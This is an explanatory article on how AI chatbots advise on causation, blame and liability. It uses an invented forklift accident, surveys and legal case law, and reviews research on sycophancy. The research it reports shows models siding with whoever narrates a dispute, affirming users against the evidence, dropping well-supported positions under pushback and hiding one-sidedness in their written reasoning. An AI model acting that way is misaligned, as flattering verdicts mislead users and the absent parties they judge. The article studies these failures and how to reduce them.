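# How AI systems should advise on who caused harm and who is to blame

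## What an AI is asked when it is asked who is to blame

Attributing fault means deciding who caused a harm and who must answer for it. Judges and juries do this, as do insurers, safety investigators, managers and friends who hear one side of a quarrel. People now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A user describes an accident, a botched project or an argument with a sister and asks whose fault it was. That question contains at least five separate questions, and the quality of the answer depends partly on which one it addresses.

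### Five questions in one

"What happened?" is a question of fact about who did what, in which order, and what each person knew. "Whose conduct contributed?" is about actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event, as opposed to general truths such as "smoking causes cancer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that Anglo-American courts mostly answer the second question with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

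The other three questions are about what follows for the people involved. Responsibility is how far a person must answer for an outcome, given their part in it, their control and their duties. Blame is the moral criticism a person still deserves after excuses and justifications have been weighed. Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it can exist without blame.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, draw similar distinctions from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain one another's conduct. In their account, helping to cause an event is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for blame. The judgment depends on whether the person meant to do the act, acted freely, knew or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented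 it, and had a duty to do so.

In one of their test stories, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks the one where workers are cleaning, and the strike injures them. The general, the platoon leader and a soldier all helped cause the injuries. But the general did not know the workers were there, the platoon leader knew and chose that building anyway, and the soldier knew but was under orders. Answering "who was at fault?" with a single name would leave out most of these differences.

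The answers also differ in ordinary cases. Suppose a sober, attentive driver within the speed limit hits a child who runs out from between parked cars. The driving was a cause of the injury, but the driver deserves no blame. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses has injured nobody, but he deserves a great deal of blame for the act itself. A firm that takes every precaution when blasting rock may still have to pay for a cracked wall next door. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault.

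Blame without liability is common too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have occurred had the person acted. The exceptions cover people who had a special relationship to the victim, had undertaken to help or had created the danger. A stranger who watches someone drown in shallow water may therefore not be liable, though most people would blame him.

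### The warehouse case

An invented accident helps keep the questions apart. Lee, a warehouse mechanic, skipped a brake check on a forklift. A proper check would have caught the worn brakes. Dana drove that forklift above the site speed limit. Priya, a visiting courier, walked outside the marked path, and the forklift failed to stop and broke her ankle. Omar, a supervisor, had told Dana to hurry. Dana did not mention Omar's instruction when first describing the accident.

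The case has two versions, which differ in one physical fact. In version A, it took both the worn brakes and the speed to cause the accident, so either sound brakes or a lawful speed would have prevented it. In version B, either was enough. The forklift was going too fast for even sound brakes to stop it in time, and its brakes were too worn to stop it in time even at a lawful speed. Version B is a case of overdetermination, a harm with two or more causes, each sufficient alone. Lee and Dana do the same things in both versions, with the same knowledge and motives.

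| Question | What it turns on in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Dana's speed, the state of the brakes, where Priya was walking, what Omar said |
| Whose conduct contributed? | Whether the accident would have happened without the skipped check, the speed, Priya's route or Omar's instruction |
| Who is responsible? | Whose job it was to check the brakes, keep to the limit and guide visitors, and how much control each person had |
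| Who deserves blame? | Whether Lee had a good reason to skip the check, whether Dana could have refused Omar, whether Priya knew about the path |
| Who is liable? | What the local law requires of the workers, of their employer and of Priya herself |

Dana's message to a chatbot would probably be much shorter than the table, perhaps "A courier stepped outside the lines and I hit her. Was it my fault?" That message doesn't show which row Dana has in mind. The best clue is often what Dana plans to do with the answer.

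### What people use the answer for, and how many ask

Chatbots are now common enough that many people ask them these questions. About half of US adults use one, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. The survey closest to the subject, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults online had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. That group includes people who chat with a model purely for amusement.

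Within this 27% of online adults, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Some 30% had used AI to deal with legal matters, 29% to talk about problems in personal relationships and 26% about problems in work relationships. That makes about 14% of all online adults for difficult situations and 7 to 8% for each of the other three uses. The true shares may be higher, because the pollsters put these questions only to the 27%, and someone who had consulted a chatbot about a tenancy dispute and nothing else personal could have fallen outside that group. But people can seek advice about a dispute without asking who is to blame, and the poll didn't count separately those who asked.

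In the legal setting, an answer helps someone decide whether to complain, claim, settle or defend. If Priya is told that the accident was her own doing, she may never make a claim. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, gives the most direct evidence that people use AI for legal disputes. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who reported a legal dispute in the last two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

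Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their chats. They had asked about their rights and whether their own solicitor had behaved reasonably, and had the chatbot draft complaint letters and refund requests. Many also wanted reassurance. One, describing possible medical negligence, asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of what had happened. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on AI alone, but chatbot users were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice than other people with disputes (33.9% against 44.6%). YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, found that 27% thought public AI tools should be allowed to give personalised legal advice and 45% thought they should not.

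At work, the answer tends to end up in an incident report, a disciplinary decision or a grievance. It may also change how the workplace runs, and the choice of question matters a good deal for that. "Driver error" might be enough for a manager who wants to discipline Dana, but it would leave the brake checks unchanged. It is harder to estimate how often people ask AI about blame at work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, but that covers every kind of task. The Elon figure of 26% for problems in work relationships is more relevant, and the chats that JUSTICE collected include questions about dismissal, discrimination and workplace grievances.

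People who ask about a personal dispute want to know whether to apologise, keep arguing or end the relationship, and money or a formal ruling is rarely involved. In a YouGov poll, a quarter of adults had used AI for advice on a personal matter, and half said they would not consider it. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's Claude models sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, so relationship guidance made up less than 1% of the sample. These figures are compatible because the poll counts people and the logs count conversations, so someone who asks about one quarrel a year is counted in the poll but adds only one conversation to the logs.

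The answers can affect what people do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with a model. Some were given a sycophantic model, which affirmed them beyond what the evidence supported. They rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those whose model did not take their side, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many fewer people went on to apologise.

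### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes an answer such as "Dana was mostly at fault" one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It converts the tokens of the user's message into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far for the purpose of continuing it. From that state the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this cycle guarantees that the model has checked the facts or run a but-for test before the word "Dana" appears.

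Training sets the probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text, much of it written by people arguing about who was in the wrong, and then adjust it towards responses that human or automated graders score highly. For example, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and had a second copy of Claude grade them against the company's written statement of how the model should behave. A model's verdict on Dana therefore depends partly on choices that developers made long before the accident.

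Yu and colleagues looked at the moment of the verdict itself. They asked how far each person in a story should be held responsible, or be blamed, and allowed four replies: no, low, medium or high. That reduced the verdict to a single label. They recorded the hidden state *z* from which the model predicted the label and fitted a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one feature of the story off the state. For foreknowledge, say, the probe estimates

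*p*(the person foresaw or should have foreseen the harm) = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*),

where *w* is a learned direction, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then shifted the hidden state a little way along a direction derived from *w*, let the model produce its label again and checked whether the verdict had moved. Shifts in random directions served as a control.

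Some of the five dimensions could be read from the hidden states, and shifting the states along those dimensions changed verdicts the way attribution theory predicts. This suggests that the verdicts depend, at least in part, on considerations that people also use. The 32 models still did not fully agree with the human labels, though larger models did better.

Finding this out required measuring the model's internal states directly. The reasons a model writes out for its user are weaker evidence. Reasons written after the verdict cannot have produced it, because the model generates them to fit a verdict already in the text. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and this helps shape the verdict, since each token depends on the ones before it. But the hidden states can also carry information that the written reasoning leaves out, such as who is telling the story or whose mistake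 comes first. A paragraph about Dana's speed would read the same whether the speed or the order of the sentences settled the verdict, so finding out which did requires changing the order and asking again.

Users have little reason to suspect any of this from the way an AI's answer is written. In the full tables of the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser 2026), 42% of those who use AI for social or personal purposes agreed that AI makes moral judgments about right and wrong, and 28% disagreed. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed their view.

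### The order of the steps

The five questions have a natural order because most of them depend on the answer to an earlier one. The facts come first, because nobody can assess Omar's instruction without knowing that he gave it. The second step is to test whether each act made a difference, which is where versions A and B diverge. Several acts will usually pass that test, so the next step is to decide which of them is the main cause, and then how far legal responsibility extends. After that come blame, including excuses and justifications, and the division of responsibility among Lee, Dana, Omar and Priya, if anyone needs shares. The AI can then write an answer for Dana. The remaining topics are how to word that answer, what courts and workplaces may do with it, and how to test the model that wrote it.

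## Establishing what happened from one person's account

When Dana asks a chatbot about the accident, the chatbot has only Dana's account to go on. It cannot question Priya, test the brakes or read the site rules. Before it can give useful advice about fault, it has to work out which parts of the account are facts and what the account leaves out.

Suppose Dana sends a fuller message than the one-line version: "I was going a little fast and a courier wandered out of the walkway without looking. I braked but the forklift barely slowed. Lee obviously never checked those brakes. Was it my fault?"

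### Sorting the account and asking for what is missing

A sound procedure is to separate the reported facts from inferences and loaded words, list what the other people involved would say, and then ask for any missing facts that could change the verdict.

Dana gives a firsthand report of driving fast, braking and seeing a courier outside the walkway. "Without looking" is a guess about Priya's attention, and the remark about Lee is an inference from how the forklift slowed. That inference is correct, but Dana could not know that from the driver's seat, since a heavy load or a wet floor would also lengthen the stop. "Wandered" makes Priya sound careless, and "a little" makes the speed sound harmless. A neutral version would say "walked" and give the speed and the limit.

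Inferences about someone's motives are especially easy to mistake for facts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models hold up when users press them, gives the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants to draft a complaint. The missed deadline does not establish intent. Records of an excessive workload would suggest another explanation, while a verified message in which the colleague admitted holding work back would support the suspicion. A model should revise its view when it sees such evidence, but not because the team lead is senior, is upset or has repeated the accusation.

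The model then lists what the others would say. Priya might say that pallets blocked the path, that nobody had shown her the route or that Dana never sounded the horn. Lee might say that someone had called the mechanics away to a more urgent job. Omar is not mentioned in the account, but most warehouses have a supervisor, who would have a version too.

All of these are guesses, useful only as a source of questions. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective mistaking*, tested in 25 experiments whether imagining another person's point of view helps people predict that person's thoughts, feelings or preferences. It did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, reduced it, but talking to the other person did help. The experiments tested people, but a model that imagines Priya's reply also gains no new information about her. *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples in conflict, makes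 the similar point that stepping back from one's own feelings can calm a person down but cannot supply the partner's account.

The model can decide which facts to ask about by checking whether different answers would change its verdict. It matters whether anyone had told Dana to go faster, but not what Priya was delivering. The distance that sound brakes would have needed at Dana's speed also matters, because it separates version A of the accident from version B. Dana probably can't provide that distance, so the model should say that finding it would take a brake test or the site's investigation.

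The model then asks Dana for the facts Dana can supply. It doesn't know that Omar exists, so it has to ask an open question: "Was anyone giving you instructions or setting your pace at the time?" That is better than "Were you under pressure?", which suggests an excuse. Two or three questions are usually enough, and if Dana can't answer them, the model can still give a conditional verdict.

Suppose Dana now mentions Omar's instruction to hurry. This doesn't change what physically happened or whether Dana's speed made a difference. But Omar's words may also be a cause, if Dana would have kept to the limit without them. Omar's responsibility depends on his duty as a supervisor to enforce that limit. Dana may be less to blame, depending on whether "hurry" meant "ignore the limit" and on what would have happened to a driver who refused. Anyone dividing responsibility now has to consider a share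 for Omar, and the employer's legal position may change because the instruction came from a supervisor.

Dana's story had left out Omar, and the omission worked against Dana. A model that discounted every user's story to allow for self-serving bias would have judged Dana too harshly. Simply believing the story would also have been a mistake, because Omar would never have come up.

### How the narrator's position changes the verdict

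Asking questions fills gaps in the account, but a model may favour the person telling the story even when nothing is missing. Researchers test for this with a perspective swap, which presents the same dispute with a different party as the user or narrator.

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026) used arguments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, in which crowdworkers had already labeled the personal attacks. They kept only conversations with exactly one attack, which always came in the last message, so each had a known attacker and at least one other speaker. They then replaced one speaker's username with "Me" in the transcript and the answer options, and changed nothing else. In the neutral version, everyone kept their username.

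Farzi and colleagues tested whether models could detect that a conversation ended in a personal attack, identify the attacker, and determine whose behaviour was more problematic. They ran each task with the attacking message visible and again with it hidden. The table gives the percentage of answers that detected the attack, identified the attacker, or picked the attacker's behaviour as more problematic.

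| Task | Attack | Neutral | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Visible | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 |
| Detect the attack | Hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 17.1 |
| Name the attacker | Visible | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 15.3 |
| Name the attacker | Hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 | 30.5 |
| Assign blame | Visible | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 26.8 |
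| Assign blame | Hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 |

One measure of the effect, the perspective range, is the score when someone else is "Me" minus the score when the attacker is "Me". The range for blame was 70.5 − 58.5 = 12 percentage points with the attack visible and 16.5 points with it hidden. For detecting the attack, it was close to zero. The name therefore mattered most when the question called for judgment and there was little evidence.

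The corruption rate covers only the judgments that were correct in the neutral version:

corruption rate = (correct, then wrong) / (correct, then wrong + correct both times),

where "then" means after the attacker became "Me". With the attack visible, 26.8% of the correct blame judgments went wrong. Some of that switching is chance, because the models picked their answers with a degree of randomness. When they had to detect an attack they could not see, renaming the attacker barely moved the average, and 17.1% of the correct answers switched all the same. The 8.2-point fall in blame is the safer estimate of what the name itself did.

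The apparent improvement when someone else was "Me" is also misleading, because in a two-person conversation a model that simply avoids blaming "Me" will name the attacker. The gain over the neutral version in naming the attacker was 13.1 points with two speakers and disappeared with six. Even when the models detected the attack, they blamed the attacker 57.7% of the time when the attacker was "Me", compared with 67.7% in the neutral version.

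A provoked attacker may not be the worse party, but provocation cannot explain why the verdict changed when the name changed, because any provocation is present in every version.

A bigger limitation is the choice of models. Three were small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the fourth was the older gpt-4.1-mini. The effect also varied widely between models. Making the attacker "Me" cut blame by 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.1 in gpt-4.1-mini. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems.

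Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to what a user does. They wrote up 60 disputes over matters such as shared property, loans and work, with one paragraph from each party. The model always saw both paragraphs, and they swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". They measured its preference in logits, the logarithm of the odds. Making a party the user raised support for that party in both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, even though the models had read both accounts. The average shift was 9.3 logits in GPT-4.1, enough to move it from 99% for one side to 99% for the other, and 16.1 logits in Qwen2.5-7B.

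### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where readers decided against the poster, the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by much of the same team, added a test that presented moral conflicts from each side. In 48% of the conflicts, the models told both the wronged party and the party at fault that they were not in the wrong.

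In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated that test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They ran it on the consumer websites and through the API, the connection that programmers use. Most of the public uses the websites, but a review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on APIs. The table shows the percentage of disputes in which the model cleared both sides.

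| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

For three of the four, the API figure understates what an ordinary user would get, but for DeepSeek it greatly overstates it. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the websites caused the differences.

Unlike Christian and Mazor's results, these rates don't separate favouring the user from accepting an incomplete account, because the two sides' stories differ in content as well as narrator. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she had "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A model could clear them both without favouring its user if it accepted two accounts that each leave something out. The test also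 allowed only "guilty" or "not guilty" as answers, with no explanation, so it can't show how often these models would have asked a question first.

Anthropic also ran an automatic classifier over real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. Pushback from users seems to increase sycophancy. The rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without, and users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations, against 15% on average elsewhere.

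An answer can be sycophantic without openly agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a separate form, in which a model leaves out a relevant concern or another point of view because raising it would be uncomfortable. A model could do this by giving Dana three accurate paragraphs about Priya's route and never mentioning the speed. The paper also lists the opposite error, "false balance toward absent parties", in which a model hedges on something correct to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If Dana has the brake report and it shows worn brakes, the model should not treat the wear as an open question out of fairness to Lee.

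### What taking the user's side does to the user

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, including the live-chat experiment on real conflicts. In the other two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the readers. In one experiment, the affirming reply made participants rate themselves 62% more in the right and left them 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the other, the figures were 43% and 21%. The live chats had smaller effects in the same direction.

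Participants also trusted the affirming model more, rating its competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

All three experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones. None included a group that received no advice, so some of the gap may come from the critical replies making people more contrite.

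In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies as well as the verdict, making some warm and humanlike and others neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, probably because changing the tone doesn't change the content. "Your action was justified" gives the same verdict as a friendlier sentence and also leaves out the other person. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often than the critical ones did. A neutral style could even do harm if it makes the model seem impartial, because in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

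Telling people that the adviser was an AI didn't protect them either. Cheng and colleagues showed two groups the same replies, telling one that a person had written them and the other that an AI had. The second group thought less of the advice and trusted it less, but its judgments shifted about as much. A general warning about the source gives a reader no specific reason to doubt the verdict and no information about the other side of the quarrel. Staying neutral is not a safe alternative, since people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

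### Is Reddit a fair yardstick, and is support a fault?

The 51% figure assumes that Reddit's readers were right, and they are one online community with its own norms. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the finding held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. The readers had seen only the poster's account and still found the poster in the wrong, so missing information is a poor excuse for a model that took the poster's side. The figure doesn't measure how often models misjudge disputes in general, because the sample contained only posters whom the readers had faulted.

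The perspective swap depends much less on Reddit. When the text is identical and only the labels change, as in the disputes Christian and Mazor used, a changed verdict is an error regardless of who was right. The experiments on people are more open to the objection than they seem. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may well have been right.

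The other complaint is that people in distress need support before they need an assessment. Therapists are divided on this. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), one clinician said affirming a client helps because validation may be what the situation calls for, while others said it hinders because it doesn't challenge the client's thinking. Several favored agreement early on and some challenge later.

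Most of this conflict goes away when the model acknowledges the user's feelings separately from judging who is at fault. "That sounds frightening, and it makes sense that you keep going over it" acknowledges Dana's distress without saying anything about Priya. Some standard measures blur this distinction. *ELEPHANT* also scores replies on whether they validate the user, and Pulipaka and colleagues object that this can count warranted warmth as a failure.

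Those scores are also shaky because Klem and Peters relied on GPT-4o to judge whether a reply had accepted the user's framing of events. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o judged that 53% had, while two human annotators put the figure at 31% and 36%. The count of disputes in which a model clears both sides is better evidence because it doesn't need a grader.

### Newer models and possible remedies

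Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a preferred answer. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 tested for sycophancy and 110 tested whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared. Without special instructions, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26% of the 390 scenarios, the lowest rate, GPT-6-Astra in 27%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%, the highest. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, and nearly all the failures came after the first reply. Failures were most frequent in conversations about family and friends.

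The scenarios are meant to be hard, and the selection favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. Failure rates in ordinary conversations are therefore probably lower. Few of the scenarios are likely to be disputes over fault. Even so, the results suggest that sycophancy remains a problem in newer models.

Telling the models to prioritize accuracy cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% in Gemini. But it also made them colder. In the relevant scenarios, the rate of failing to properly acknowledge what users had shared rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in GPT-6-Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% in Gemini. A third prompt, which asked for proportionate warmth as well as accuracy, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and 24.9% in Gemini without making them colder than before. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring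 rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Instructions worked much less well for Christian and Mazor. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it swung 5.9 logits against the user on average. Qwen2.5-7B stayed heavily biased towards the user whatever they told it. Newer models may follow such instructions better. But Pulipaka and colleagues did not swap the parties, so their results don't directly show whether the accuracy prompt biased verdicts against the user.

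Training can also help. Anthropic built practice scenarios from the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then tested models by having them continue relationship guidance conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim the scenarios caused the drop.

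*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that having a model reason step by step before it answers reduces sycophancy overall, but that the reasoning can disguise the sycophancy that remains. The written argument may be coherent but consider only one side. This is a reason to make the model list the other party's likely points, as the procedure above does, rather than only tell it to think carefully.

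The most direct remedy is to hide which party is the user. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and put the question to a fresh copy of the model. That copy cannot favour the user, because nothing in the text identifies them. They then showed this blind verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted it 79% of the time, though more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). A developer could avoid this bias by using the blind verdict directly.

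In the experiment, both parties had written an account, but Dana's chatbot has only Dana's. Changing "I" to "Person D" would still leave "wandered" and "a little fast" in the text, and Omar's instruction would still be missing.

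## Testing whether an act made a difference

Once the facts are as clear as possible, the next step is to determine whose conduct contributed to the harm. Careless conduct sometimes contributes nothing, and courts and philosophers have developed several tests for whether it did. The tests give the same answer for version A of the warehouse accident but different answers for version B.

### The but-for test

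Courts usually start with the but-for test. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks a careful version of this test into four steps:

1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that was supposedly negligent.
3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to make it lawful, and with nothing else changed.
4. Ask whether the person would probably have escaped the injury.

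"Probably" means more likely than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The injured person normally has to prove it.

The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night watchmen came to a London hospital. They had been vomiting since they drank some tea at about five o'clock. The doctor on duty did not examine them, and told a nurse over the phone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The injury was his death, the negligent conduct was the failure to see him, and the lawful alternative was to examine and admit him. Even if the doctor had done that, there was little or no chance that Mr Barnett would have received the antidote in time, so the judge found that the hospital was not liable for his death,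 although it had breached its duty.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, insists that the test should look at the aspect of the conduct that made it wrongful. Dana's driving as a whole was a but-for cause of the collision, because there would have been no collision if Dana had not been driving. But driving a forklift was Dana's job. The wrongful part was the speed, so the right comparison is Dana driving the same route at the site limit. If Dana's forklift certificate had expired the week before, driving without one would also have been wrongful, but it would not have been a but-for cause of the collision, because a valid certificate would not have slowed the forklift down.

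Robertson describes how courts handle a road accident much like Dana's. A speeding motorist hits a pedestrian and argues that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed. The judge will probably tell the jury to find for the pedestrian on causation if they find that the injury probably would not have happened at a safe speed.

In version A, the accident would not have happened if the brakes had been sound, if the speed had been lawful, or if Priya had stayed on the marked path. Lee's, Dana's and Priya's acts are therefore all but-for causes.

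A harm often has several but-for causes. The US Supreme Court relied on this in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned the federal ban on firing people "because of" their sex. The employers argued that they had fired workers for being gay or transgender, rather than for their sex. The court changed one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changed. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. His sexual orientation is also a but-for cause, but that does not give the employer a defense.

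People often treat one cause as the only cause. Wright describes *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a California case about a child who drowned. The defence lawyer used the "but for" wording in the jury instructions to argue that the claim failed if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause of the drowning. A chatbot could make the same mistake with Dana. "This wouldn't have happened if the courier had stayed on the path" is true in version A, but it doesn't affect whether the speed was also a cause.

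### Where the test breaks down

The best-known problem with the but-for test is overdetermination. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, the test implies that neither caused the loss, because without one fire, the other would still have burned it down.

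Version B has the same structure, but the but-for test gives a worse result. Under the test, neither Lee's nor Dana's conduct made a difference, because only Priya could have changed the outcome alone, by staying on the path. A model that relied on the test would tell Dana that only Priya, who broke her ankle, had made a difference.

Dismissals can also have two sufficient reasons, for example when an employer would have fired a woman for her poor work alone or for her sex alone. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a sex discrimination case that Robertson quotes, Justice Kennedy wrote in dissent that any standard below but-for amounts to liability without causation. But in 1991 Congress amended the law so that a worker can establish discrimination by showing that sex was "a motivating factor". If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it has still broken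 the law but does not owe damages.

In preemption, one cause produces the harm before another can. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the stock example of Jim, who is both stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If he dies of the stab wound before the poison takes effect, the stabbing killed him, but it fails the but-for test because the poison would have killed him anyway. This differs from the two fires because the poison never took effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts hold the stabber in such a case liable for the death, but not the poisoner.

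Far too many omissions pass the test. A colleague who walked past the forklift that morning could have tested the brakes, and in version A that would have prevented the accident. Courts mostly avoid this problem by first asking who had a duty to act.

The other difficulty arises when two omissions overlap. Robertson discusses *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928. A company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without pressing the brake pedal. Fixing the brakes alone would not have prevented the accident, and neither would pressing the pedal alone. The court cleared the company, the only defendant, on reasoning that would have cleared the driver too. The legal scholar William Prosser thought this badly wrong. He proposed that the company and the driver had each destroyed the victim's legal claim against the other and should pay for that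 loss, but few courts have adopted the idea.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts always impose liability when two culpable acts were each sufficient for the harm, but usually do not when two culpable omissions were each sufficient. Version B combines an act, Dana's speeding, with an omission, Lee's skipped check. Neither pattern exactly fits this combination, so a model should not confidently predict what a court would decide.

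Sometimes the causal question is simple but nobody can prove the answer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so he could not show that either hunter was more likely than not to have injured him. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after breathing asbestos dust while working for several employers. Medical experts could not establish whose dust was responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk.

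Both decisions can make people pay for harm they did not cause, as one of the hunters in *Summers* probably did. The courts preferred this to leaving an injured person with nothing when every defendant had been careless. Because these rules decide who pays when the cause is uncertain, a model should not turn "a court could hold both hunters liable" into "both hunters shot him".

### The legal repairs

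One way to deal with the two fires is to ask whether each was a "substantial factor" in the loss. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US case law called Restatements, adopted this phrase in the first edition in 1934 and kept it in the second in 1965. Wright lists the considerations that courts were to weigh under the first edition, including how many other factors had contributed and to what extent, how much time had passed, and whether it looked "highly extraordinary" in hindsight that the conduct had led to the harm.

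Wright's main objection is that this confuses how far liability should extend with whether the conduct helped to produce the outcome. Whether an outcome was extraordinary may affect the first question but has no bearing on the second. The Institute removed that item from the list in 1948 for much the same reason. What remained still gives no procedure for reaching an answer. The instruction that the California court approved in *Mitchell* defined a legal cause as "a cause which is a substantial factor" in bringing about the injury, which gives a juror little help in deciding. Robertson has defended the phrase for cases in which several forces were each sufficient alone. Wright replies that a court could just ask whether each force was sufficient. A chatbot's statement that "Dana's speed was a substantial factor" has the same weakness, because it sounds like a finding but need not rest on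 any test.

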